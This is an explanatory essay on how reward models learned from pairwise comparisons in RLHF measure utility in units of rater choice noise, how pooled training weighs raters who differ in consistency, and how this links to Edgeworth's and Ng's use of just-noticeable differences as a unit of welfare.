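# Choice noise as the unit of utility in rewards learned from comparisons

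## Why rewards learned from comparisons are measured in choice noise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tone or how much detail an answer needs. They usually start by training a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect judgements of its answers from people called raters and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a number. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher numbers. This last step depends entirely on the reward model's numbers, but it is not obvious what one unit of them means.

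Developers usually show a rater two responses and ask which is better, instead of asking for marks out of ten, because marks are hard to compare. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, a manual written mainly for research on image quality, warn that people use a rating scale differently from one another, and that one person may use it differently on different days. With comparisons, nobody has to know what a seven means, so the problem of matching one person's scale to another's seems to go away, but it returns later through the noise in raters' choices.

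*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. This adds one record to the reward model's training data, containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not how much better the preferred answer was or whether the rater hesitated.

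### From comparisons to a number

To get from such lines to rewards, a developer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets it out like this. Every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Now write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and the expression becomes

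P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and 4 into 98%.

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. For each line of data they score both responses and minimise the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it puts the chosen response 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. A wide gap therefore lowers the loss a little when raters agree with it and raises it much more when they don't, so the best size for the gap depends on how often they agree. If 73% of answers for a pair favour x, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. If 88% favour x, it is lowest at a gap of 2, so training converts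 how often people choose x into how far ahead the model scores it.

In practice, hardly any pair of responses is compared more than once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. The data for a reward model typically contain half as many comparisons as responses. The reward model therefore has to use similar pairs to estimate how often people would choose one response over the other. This makes the estimate rougher, but the quantity being estimated is the same.

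The Bradley–Terry loss is still the standard loss for preferences. Lambert (September 2026 edition) calls it the canonical implementation and says that developers do most preference tuning with it. Other losses exist, and for tasks with checkable answers developers can train on correctness instead of preference.

### The rater's own noise

The formula so far has no rater in it. Suppose a particular rater has a utility u(x) for each response, meaning how good the response is by that rater's lights. When the rater reads two responses, some randomness gets into each impression, and the rater picks whichever response makes the better impression at that moment. Sun and colleagues derive the two common choice models in this way. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the difference between them follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry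 model with one extra parameter:

P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

Economists call this the logit model of choice. If the random parts follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model, which descends from work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s:

P(x over y) = Φ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In both formulas, the consistency parameter β is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise. In the logit case β is 1/b, where b is the scale of the Gumbel noise in each impression; in the probit case it is 1/(s√2), where s is the standard deviation of the normal noise. When β is near zero, every choice is close to a coin flip. When β is large, the rater picks the response with the higher utility nearly every time. Logit and probit give similar predictions, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice between them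 a matter of preference.

The source of this randomness is somewhat ambiguous. On the usual reading, as Sun and colleagues describe it, each annotator answers deterministically, with a personal bias, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator out of a population. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use one normal curve to cover both disagreement between observers and a single observer's changes of mind. The choice noise in one person's β covers only changes of mind, where the same rater compares the same two responses again and gives a different answer. A dataset with one answer per pair and no record of the rater mixes this noise with disagreement between raters, and nothing in the loss separates them.

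### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference u(x) − u(y) enters either formula, so adding 10 to the utility of every response changes no probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons identify only differences in reward, which means that more comparison data would not determine the absolute level. You can't tell from a reward of 3.2 alone whether a response is good, and developers can set the zero point wherever they like.

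The scale has a second freedom, and this one causes more trouble. Multiply every utility by a positive number c and divide β by the same c. The changes cancel:

(β/c) × (c·u(x) − c·u(y)) = β(u(x) − u(y)).

Doubling both the differences between a rater's utilities and the noise in their choices leaves every choice probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine the product βu, but not β or u separately.

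Researchers have handled this problem in different ways. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting models to individual users, writes the noise as a temperature τ, which is 1/β in the notation above, and notes that scaling a user's reward weights and τ by the same factor leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. It therefore requires each user's weights to sum to one. With sufficiently varied comparisons, the data then determine τ, so users can differ in consistency. This constraint is still a convention, but it fixes the scale of utility instead of the noise by giving every user the same total weight. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the harder case where the noise may differ between responses. It proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average reward and the noise, and adds data on the chance that a response exceeds each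 of two fixed levels of utility.

Standard training sets β to 1. Most descriptions of RLHF don't mention this because the Bradley–Terry formula, as Lambert and others write it, has no β. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model, with an adjustable amount of logistic noise, and lists the assumptions that reduce it to Bradley–Terry. One of them is that the noise scale equals 1. Economists who fit logit models to people's choices also set the scale to 1, for the same reason. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire says that this is common because only the scale's products with the other coefficients are identified. He warns that the scale still exists even though the data can't identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

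With β set to 1, training recovers the reward r = βu (plus the arbitrary constant). A rater's reward gap is the rater's utility difference divided by the spread of the rater's own noise, so the noise remains in the model as the unit of measurement.

The size of the numbers also depends on how much noise the analyst treats as one unit. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, gives the variance of the noise in a logit model as π²/6, or about 1.6. Logit coefficients are therefore about a quarter larger (a factor of √1.6) than those of an equivalent model whose noise has a variance of 1, even though the choices are the same.

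### Just-noticeable differences

Psychologists have an older unit of this kind, the just-noticeable difference (JND). It is the smallest difference that a person detects reliably, such as how much heavier a weight must be before someone can tell. Accuracy rises gradually with the size of the difference, so "reliably" has to be defined as a percentage of correct answers. When people must pick one of two options, guessing gives 50% correct answers, so the usual threshold is 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, an experiment related to eye movements, fits a logistic curve to people's answers and takes the difference at which the curve reaches 75% as the JND.

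For the Bradley–Terry model the conversion takes two lines. Let Δ be the utility difference that a rater chooses correctly, by the rater's own lights, in 75% of trials. Then

σ(βΔ) = 0.75, so e^(−βΔ) = 1/3, and βΔ = ln 3,

Δ = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β.

One JND corresponds to the earlier case in which one item is three times as strong as the other. In utility, a JND is small for a consistent rater and large for a noisy one. The reward gap is βΔ, so β cancels and one JND is ln 3, or about 1.10 reward units, for every rater. At two JNDs, about 2.20 reward units, a rater chooses the better response 90% of the time.

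The same holds in the probit model, with different numbers. A standard normal curve has 75% of its area below 0.674, so with β = 1 a JND is 0.674 units. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that nobody knows the size of the noise, and they follow a common practice of choosing it so that a 75% share corresponds to a distance of 1. This requires the difference between two impressions to have a standard deviation of 1/0.674, or 1.4826. On their scale, a distance of 2 corresponds to a 91% share, compared with 90% for two JNDs under the logit model.

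Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also object to the name "just-noticeable difference" (JND). A blurred photograph and a grainy one are visibly different, so by the ordinary meaning of "noticeable" they are many JNDs apart. But people may split evenly on which has the better quality, and then the distance between them on the quality scale is zero. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore speak of just-objectionable differences. The same objection applies to rewards, because raters of language models also judge quality. A JND of reward is a JND of preference, and two responses with a reward gap of zero may have hardly a word in common.

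### One utility difference, two reward gaps

Suppose two raters, Ines and Omar, both value response x exactly 1 unit of utility more than response y, on a common scale that the comparisons themselves cannot provide. Ines chooses consistently, with β = 4, so she picks x with probability σ(4), or 98%. Omar chooses less consistently, with β = 1, so he picks x with probability σ(1), or 73%. Fitting a separate reward model to each rater, with β set to 1 as usual, gives a gap between x and y of 4 for Ines and 1 for Omar.

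A third rater, Ruth, is as noisy as Omar but cares four times as much which response wins.

| Rater | Utility difference | β | Chooses x | Reward gap | Gap in JNDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 4 | 98% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ruth | 4 | 1 | 98% | 4 | 3.6 |

Ines and Ruth produce the same data, so training gives them the same reward gap, even though Ines's gap comes from low noise in her choices and Ruth's from a strong preference.

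This does no harm as long as each reward model serves one person. Dividing all of Ines's rewards by 4 would not change her ranking of responses or any comparison between her own gaps, such as whether moving from y to x matters more to her than moving from z to y. The change can also be offset in the third step of RLHF, where developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the ideal solution in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(t·r), where r is the response's reward and t sets how hard the developer pushes towards reward. Dividing all of Ines's rewards by 4 and multiplying t by 4 therefore gives exactly the same trained model. If the developer leaves t alone, larger gaps do change the model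 more, but adjusting t undoes that.

When several people share one scale, the adjustment is no longer possible because the same t applies to everybody. Changing t stretches or shrinks all the gaps together, so it cannot change the ratio of Ines's gap to Omar's.

Developers routinely put all raters on one scale by fitting a single reward model to their pooled comparisons, without modelling who gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth. They argue that once raters really disagree, fitting a reward model is no longer only an estimation problem but also a way of aggregating preferences. Suppose instead that Omar wants y as much as Ines wants x. Their utilities cancel, at 1 against 1, but their noise-scaled gaps are 4 against 1 in favour of x. A pooled model will also lean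 towards x, because Ines's answers are more one-sided than Omar's. This lean amounts to an interpersonal comparison, a claim that Ines's gain from x is larger than Omar's loss, although nobody asked either of them how much they cared.

Setting β = 1 for everybody may be a factual assumption that all raters are equally noisy, which is probably false and which someone could in principle correct. Or it may be a judgement that differences should count relative to each person's own noise, in which case Ines's advantage needs no correcting.

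The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth and, more recently, the economists Yew-Kwang Ng, Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa defend something like the second reading, on which one person's just-noticeable gain counts as much as anyone else's. In the tradition of Thurstone and of the choice models that economists use, the unit is only a measuring convention, like feet or metres, and can't establish whose preference is stronger. A statistician who thinks the raters are all trying to judge the same fact will treat noise as error and give Ines more weight because she is more likely to be right, regardless of how much she cares. Some voting theorists would count each comparison as a vote and not use the answers to estimate how far apart the options are in value.

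## What pooled training adds up when raters differ in consistency

How strongly does pooled training lean towards Ines, and does the lean keep growing as a rater becomes more consistent? In the simplest case, n raters compare two responses, x and y, equally often, and enough times that chance no longer affects the totals.

### The pooled gap for two responses

Write Δ_i for rater i's utility difference between x and y, positive if the rater prefers x and negative if the rater prefers y. Rater i has consistency parameter β_i and picks x with probability σ(β_iΔ_i). Because everyone answers equally often, the share of answers that favour x is the plain average of these probabilities:

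p̄ = (1/n) × [σ(β_1Δ_1) + … + σ(β_nΔ_n)].

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this average the pooled win probability. Nothing else about the raters affects the fitted model, because the standard loss drops the index identifying who answered. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for differences between raters, points out this omission.

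If the model puts x ahead of y by a gap g, the average loss per answer is

−p̄ log σ(g) − (1 − p̄) log(1 − σ(g)).

The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p̄. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(g) = p̄, which means

g = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)).

This function of p̄ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. For many responses, Halpern and colleagues give the condition that the best fit must match each response's average win rate (its Borda score). With two responses there is only one pair to match, so the model reproduces p̄ exactly.

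Pooled training therefore averages the raters' probabilities first and converts the average into a reward afterwards. For small differences this order hardly matters. Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, and near one half the logit is almost the same line in reverse, 4(p − 1/2). Putting one into the other gives

g ≈ (1/n) × [β_1Δ_1 + … + β_nΔ_n].

The right-hand side is the noise-weighted average of the raters' utility differences, with each difference multiplied by that rater's β. If Ines (β = 4) gains 0.1 from x and Omar (β = 1) loses 0.1, the noise-weighted average is (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the exact pooled gap is 0.148.

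### One Ines against several Omars

Now return to the case where Ines gains 1 and Omar loses 1. She picks x 98.2% of the time and he picks it 26.9% of the time, so

p̄ = (0.982 + 0.269)/2 = 0.625 and g = ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51.

Response x gets the higher reward. If the developer then trains the language model with t = 1, the gap of 0.51 multiplies the odds of x over y by 1.67.

Omar can force a tie only by picking y as reliably as Ines picks x. With his β of 1, that takes a utility loss of 4, four times what Ines gains. Between two opposed raters, the one with the larger βΔ always wins, however large the differences are. The approximation gets only the size of the gap wrong.

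With more raters it can also fail on who wins. Suppose that further raters join who are just like Omar.

| Omars against one Ines | Share choosing x | Pooled gap | Noise-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | +0.51 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| 2 | 0.507 | +0.03 | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| 3 | 0.447 | −0.21 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
| 4 | 0.412 | −0.36 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Ines narrowly outweighs two raters like Omar, but three outweigh her. If pooling added up noise-weighted utilities, she would still outweigh three and would tie with four. Under majority rule, two would outweigh her.

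### The cap at one vote

Ines loses to three Omars because a probability can't go above 1. A rater's push is their probability of choosing x minus one half, and x leads exactly when the pushes add up to more than zero. Ines's push is 0.482 and Omar's is −0.231, so it takes 0.482/0.231 = 2.09 Omars to balance her. A rater who always picks x has a push of 0.5, and no one can exceed that, however much they care or however consistent they are. Ines is already at 96% of this limit, and even if she never wavered, 2.16 Omars would balance her.

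The size of the differences affects how close pooling comes to the noise-weighted sum. The next table uses the same two values of β and changes only how much Ines gains and each Omar loses.

| Gain or loss for each rater | Noise-weighted average, one Omar | Pooled gap, one Omar | Omars needed to balance Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 2.09 |
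| 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

In the top row, Ines counts almost four times as much as Omar, as the noise-weighted sum predicts. In the bottom row, both are practically certain of their choices, and they count equally, as in a majority vote. As both care more about the choice, the pooled gap first grows and then shrinks, so if they cared five times as much about a choice that already matters to them, the model would become nearly indifferent.

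Pooling can disagree with both the noise-weighted sum and majority rule at once, so it is not simply a compromise between them. Suppose three raters favour x with βΔ of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, and two favour y with βΔ of 4 each. The sum favours x (10.2 against 8), and so does the majority (three against two). But the pooled share for x is only 42%, because the first rater's 10 raises it barely more than a 4 would, and the two hesitant raters choose x only slightly more than half the time.

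Only the product βΔ matters, so the same table also shows the effect of changing everyone's noise. Three Omars beat Ines when each difference is 1. If everyone's noise doubles, halving each β, it takes 3.11 Omars to balance her, so x wins although nobody's utilities have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. One type of user values them at 6, 1 and 4, and a second, equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. With the usual amount of noise, pooled training ranks the first response above the second. With twice the noise, it ranks the second above the first, matching the order of their average rewards (5 against 4.5).

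Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace the difficulty to the bend in the logistic curve. In an older voting model, each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the number of votes estimates the option's total utility and nobody has to know who voted for what. Under the logistic curve, the probability of choosing an option is not proportional to its utility. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves in the worst case. If every user gives one comparison, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for all, no method can guarantee a ratio below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. More consistent users make the problem worse, because a rater who is nearly certain gives nearly the same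 answers whether the difference in utility is large or very large.

The cap also reduces the effect of small changes in a consistent rater's utility. The slope of the choice probability with respect to utility is β × σ(βΔ) × (1 − σ(βΔ)), which is 0.071 for Ines and 0.197 for Omar. If both raters' preferences became a tenth stronger, Ines would choose x 98.8% of the time instead of 98.2%, Omar would choose it 25.0% of the time instead of 26.9%, and the pooled gap would fall from 0.51 to 0.48. Ines's answers are about as sensitive to a small change in utility as those of a rater with β = 0.29, who picks x only 57% of the time. Ines has more total influence on the result than Omar, but the result changes less when her preferences get stronger than when his do.

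### Fitting each rater separately

A developer who knows which rater gave which answer can fit a separate reward model to each rater's answers and average the results. Ines's model has a gap of 4 and Omar's a gap of −1, so the average is 1.5, which is exactly the noise-weighted average. The cap disappears because the logit turns each rater's probability back into βΔ before the averaging. With Ines and three raters like Omar, pooling and averaging lead to different winners from the same answers. The averaged gap is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 in favour of x, and the pooled gap is 0.21 in favour of y.

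Shirali and colleagues suggest this route where there are enough data to fit separate models. They show that only weighted sums, up to an added constant, give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. They take equal weights as the natural choice because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But their choice model has no β, so the rewards they average are already in units of noise. Equal weights on βu weight each person's u by their β, so a unit of Ines's utility counts four times as much as a unit of Omar's.

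In this respect averaging is more sensitive to consistency than pooling. If Ines's β rose from 4 to 40, she would outweigh 39 Omars in the average of separate models, and in the pooled model she would still lose to three. (A rater who never wavers has no finite gap to average.)

Nobody can recover the noise-weighted average without knowing who gave each answer. Four raters who each lean slightly towards y, with a gap of 0.21, pick x 44.7% of the time. Ines and three raters identical to Omar, taken together, also pick x 44.7% of the time. The two groups produce the same pooled data, but the noise-weighted average favours y in the first and x in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that with at least two types of user and two responses, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

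They also show how to recover the average without separate models. One rater of each type judges the same pair, and the answers are kept only if all the raters agree. Assuming Ines and Omar answer independently, both pick x with probability 0.982 × 0.269 = 0.264, and both pick y with probability 0.018 × 0.731 = 0.013. The odds are about 20 to 1, or e³, where the exponent is Ines's 4 minus Omar's 1. Dividing 3 by the number of raters gives 1.5 again. The method wastes a lot of data, since Ines and Omar agree only 28% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on such comparisons and reaches the right answer must discard every disagreement.

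To test how pooling affects accuracy in practice, they relabelled a public dataset of chatbot answers with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length answers. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. All three types had the same noise, so the result shows the effect of the bend in the curve but not of unequal consistency.

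### Raters who agree

Pooling distorts the result even when raters prefer the same option. Suppose Ines and Omar both gain 1 from x. Ines picks x over y 98.2% of the time and Omar 73.1%, which correspond to reward gaps of 4 and 1. The average of these gaps is 2.5, but the pooled rate of 85.7% gives a gap of only 1.79. The pooled gap is closer to Omar's because 94% of the answers in favour of y come from him, and those answers limit how large the gap can be.

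Statisticians call this effect non-collapsibility. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) describes how, in a randomised experiment, a treatment can change the log odds of recovery by the same amount in two groups but by a different amount in the groups combined. This can happen even when the randomisation is sound, because the log odds of an average are not the average of the log odds.

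Shirali and colleagues give an approximation for the size of the effect. The pooled probability is roughly

σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average of the raters' gaps, V is the variance of those gaps, and σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. When m is positive σ″ is negative, so variation between raters pulls the probability down towards one half. For Ines and Omar in agreement, m is 2.5 and V is 2.25, and the formula gives 0.857, which is correct to three decimals. When they disagree, V rises to 6.25 and the formula gives 0.52 where the true figure is 0.63, so it is a poor guide to strongly divided raters.

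A developer can't undo this shrinkage by raising t, because its size varies from pair to pair. If both raters like a third response z 1 unit less than y, the gap between y and z is 1.79, the same as between x and y. Scores that fit both gaps would have to put x 3.57 above z. But Ines picks x over z 99.97% of the time and Omar picks it 88.1% of the time, and the logit of their average is only 2.76. No set of three scores therefore fits their pooled answers, even though Ines and Omar have identical utilities and each follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

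### Conditions behind the arithmetic

In the examples so far, each rater gives the same number of answers. When the numbers differ, p̄ is the average of the raters' probabilities weighted by each rater's share of the answers. If Omar answers three times as often as Ines, the effect is the same as having three Omars, and y wins. A rater who works quickly or stays on the project longer therefore counts for more, whatever their consistency or strength of feeling.

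The derivation also assumes that everyone judges the same pair. In real datasets, raters see different pairs, so differences in consistency can become differences between kinds of comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The people comparing B with C notice the difference easily, while those comparing A with B or C mostly miss it. Most people still prefer the better response in every pair, with log odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small number. The best-fitting scores are about 2.7ε for A and 3.3ε for B, so the model ranks B first because B's wide margin over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

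Xing lets β vary from one comparison to another, because people may pay more attention to some pairs than to others. A small reward gap may mean that two responses are equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to spot. Liu and colleagues note that a rater may also be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Giving each rater a single β, as with Ines and Omar, is therefore a simplification. Xing also adds a term for default tendencies, such as favouring whichever answer comes first or looks more familiar. This term does not scale with utility, and the fitted reward absorbs it too.

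Halpern and colleagues note that many deployments replace the individual answers with a majority label before fitting. Suppose Ines and two Omars each answer once and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The label is x 46% of the time, whereas the pooled answers favour x 50.7% of the time, so this step alone turns Ines's narrow win into a loss.

### How unequal raters' noise is

Most recent work on pooled win probabilities leaves out differences in consistency. Dong and colleagues introduce a noise scale τ but set it to 1 for everyone. Gölz and colleagues use one β for all users and give each user the same number of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues allow rewards to differ between types but include no β, and Halpern and colleagues treat the population's choice shares as given. These papers are about disagreement over which response is better, and equal noise keeps the mathematics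 manageable. But assuming equal noise also settles a question about utility, because it treats every rater like Ines as if she were like Ruth, whose one-sided answers come from caring more.

Other researchers model these differences in consistency. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests the Bradley–Terry model alongside variants that give each annotator a separate noise level. Liu and colleagues list several reward-learning papers that multiply a shared reward by a rater-specific β. They say the harder problem is deciding what to estimate, such as an average utility, one for each subgroup, or one for each person.

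Few studies have measured how much β varies between people. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters set the angles, the size of each difference is known, and the slope of a person's choice curve measures β directly. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. At a difference of one step, the person with the steepest slope would choose correctly 94% of the time and the person with the shallowest 61%, so in a pooled model the first would count almost four times as much as the second. At three steps, the largest difference in the experiment, the ratio falls to 1.7. But judging angles has a right answer and tests eyesight and concentration, so people comparing chatbot answers may differ in consistency by more or less than this.

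For preferences, the evidence that people differ in consistency is ambiguous. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper on consumer choice, reports other researchers' argument that much of the variation between consumers is purely in scale, with all of one person's weights larger or smaller than another's by the same factor. Those researchers interpret this as some consumers choosing more randomly, but the same data would arise if those consumers cared less about everything.

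*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which uses harmfulness ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons, suggests that consistency may also be linked to what raters want. The more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper argues that treating annotators as interchangeable gives unstable judgements the same weight as stable ones. This is true of averaged ratings, where erratic scores can cancel out and leave a person's average unchanged. In comparisons, noise moves a person's choice probability towards 50%, so a pooled reward model already gives the erratic rater less weight. If the same link between consistency and strictness holds for comparisons, pooled training would unintentionally favour the stricter raters.

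## Noticeable differences as a fair unit: Edgeworth and Ng

The idea that noticeable differences should count equally is about a century older than reward models. It grew out of utilitarianism, the view associated with Jeremy Bentham that the right policy produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Calculating that total requires a unit, and Bentham never settled on one. He mentioned that the faintest noticeable pleasure might serve, but he did not develop this into a method. By the 1870s the economist W. S. Jevons was reasoning mathematically about one person's pleasures, but he denied that anybody could compare the pleasures of two people.

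### Edgeworth's unit

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth tried to show that Jevons had no good reason to limit comparisons of utility to a single person. His motives were both philosophical and practical. When many buyers and sellers compete, the market settles the price. When only a few parties bargain, such as a trade union and a group of employers, competition leaves a range of possible contracts and somebody has to arbitrate. Edgeworth proposed that arbitrators should maximize everyone's total utility, which requires comparing one party's gain with another's loss.

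Edgeworth took from Jevons the idea that a pleasure has an intensity and a duration, and for comparisons between groups he added the number of people who enjoy it. Clocks measure duration and a census counts people, so only intensity needed a new unit. He chose the just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He borrowed from Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt, German pioneers of experimental psychology who built scales of sensation by counting such increments. Anyone who experiences one unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one".

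Edgeworth gives the arithmetic in *The Hedonical Calculus*, an 1879 article that he reprinted in the book. If one pleasure is n times as many noticeable steps above zero as another, then giving it to one group is worth as much as giving the smaller pleasure to n times as many people for the same time. So a pleasure of 30 steps for one person equals a pleasure of 10 steps for three people, or 10 steps for one person lasting three times as long.

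Edgeworth called the equality of just perceivable increments of pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof", but he did offer something like an argument for the case of a single person. If someone prefers one such increment to another, the preferred one must be more pleasurable, since Edgeworth assumes that people prefer things only for their pleasure. But then it contains at least two noticeable steps, so it was not just perceivable after all. He added at once that this was not a deduction. The argument works only if any difference in pleasure between two increments is itself a noticeable step, which is more or less the conclusion.

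Edgeworth also saw that physicists don't measure this way. If the same added weight feels heavier on one part of the body than on another, a physicist still says the weight is the same, because the scale reads the same. Edgeworth wanted the opposite convention for pleasure, with the felt steps as the quantity, and he defended this choice "not without hesitation". He compared it to probability, where someone who has no reason to think one face of a die more likely than another treats the faces as equally likely. People agree to act on this rule although they would struggle to justify it.

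Edgeworth extended the principle to different people, so that a just perceivable increment has the same value whoever feels it and whenever. The quasi-argument for the one-person case does not apply here, because no single mind feels both increments and could prefer one of them. He replied to Jevons that the one-person case already rests on an unproved axiom, so anyone who accepts it has no special ground for rejecting the extension to different people. He was not much worried that we infer other people's increments instead of feeling them, because a poor instrument gives good results if one averages enough readings, and there are many other people to observe.

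This is a decent reply to Jevons, but it shows only that the two assumptions are open to similar doubts. It doesn't answer an economist who doubts both, as most did after the 1930s. They kept utility as a ranking of options and dropped the idea that it measured an amount.

### Preferences with a threshold

Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, replaced the unprovable axiom with a theorem. He started from finite sensibility, the fact that nobody can detect arbitrarily small differences. Someone may be unable to tell coffee with 2 spoons of sugar from coffee with 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, and yet prefer 2 to 1.8. Indifference is then not transitive. Preference still can be, so that if this person prefers a first cup to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third.

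A utility scale with a threshold describes such a person. Suppose they prefer one cup to another only when it is better by more than one unit. If each tenth of a spoon is worth 0.6 units, they don't notice a single step, but they do notice two, which are worth 1.2. Ng sets everybody's unit at the largest difference they fail to notice. With perfectly divisible goods there is no smallest noticeable difference, so the JND in his theory is the boundary between the differences people notice and those they don't.

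Two options can differ in utility on this scale even when the difference is too small to notice. The cup with 1.9 spoons is 0.6 units worse than the cup with 2, although the drinker reports no preference. Ng (2024) uses "intrinsic preference" for the ranking a person would have if they could discriminate perfectly.

So far, each person has a private scale, measured in their own JNDs. To connect the scales, Ng adds one ethical assumption, the weak majority preference criterion. For a population with an even number of people, a change from y to x raises social welfare whenever half the population or more would rather have x and nobody would rather have y. (For an odd number s, at least (s − 1)/2 people must prefer x, and at least one other person must have a utility no lower in x than in y.) The criterion is weak in the sense that readers have to accept little to agree with it. It never applies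 when someone prefers y to x, so it looks hard to reject.

### From unnoticed changes to a sum

Suppose a population has four people, Ada, Bram, Clio and Dirk, and we measure each person's utility in their own just noticeable differences (JNDs). In state x, everyone has a utility of 10.

| Person | State x | State y | State z | Change from x to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 11 | 12 | +2 |
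| Bram | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Clio | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Dirk | 10 | 9 | 8 | −2 |

Moving from x to y gives Ada and Bram exactly one unit more and Clio and Dirk exactly one unit less. Nobody notices, so the criterion does not apply directly. If Ada and Bram had instead gained 1.01 units, they would notice, Clio and Dirk would still not notice their losses, and by the criterion society would be better off than in x. If Clio and Dirk had instead lost 1.01 units while Ada and Bram gained exactly 1, only the losses would be noticeable, and society would be worse off than in x. The same holds with 1.001, 1.0001, and so on in place of 1.01. So some states as close to y as one likes are better than x, and others are worse. If social welfare changes continuously with utilities, y must be exactly as good as x.

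The move from y to z splits the group into different halves. Ada and Clio each gain one unit, and Bram and Dirk each lose one. Again nobody notices, so by the same reasoning z is exactly as good as y. Since y is exactly as good as x, z is too.

From x to z, Ada gains two units, Dirk loses two, and Bram and Clio end where they started. The argument does not depend on the starting levels or on who was in which half, so any one person can gain two units while any other loses two without changing social welfare. Repeating such exchanges shows that social welfare depends only on the unweighted sum of utilities, each measured in that person's own JNDs, and it rises as that sum rises.

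The four-person sketch has a small gap because it compares states that lie whole units apart. A welfare formula that added a tiny ripple to the sum, repeating every two units, would pass the same test. But the ripple never grows, so it makes no practical difference over gains of many JNDs and can't give Ada permanently more weight than Dirk.

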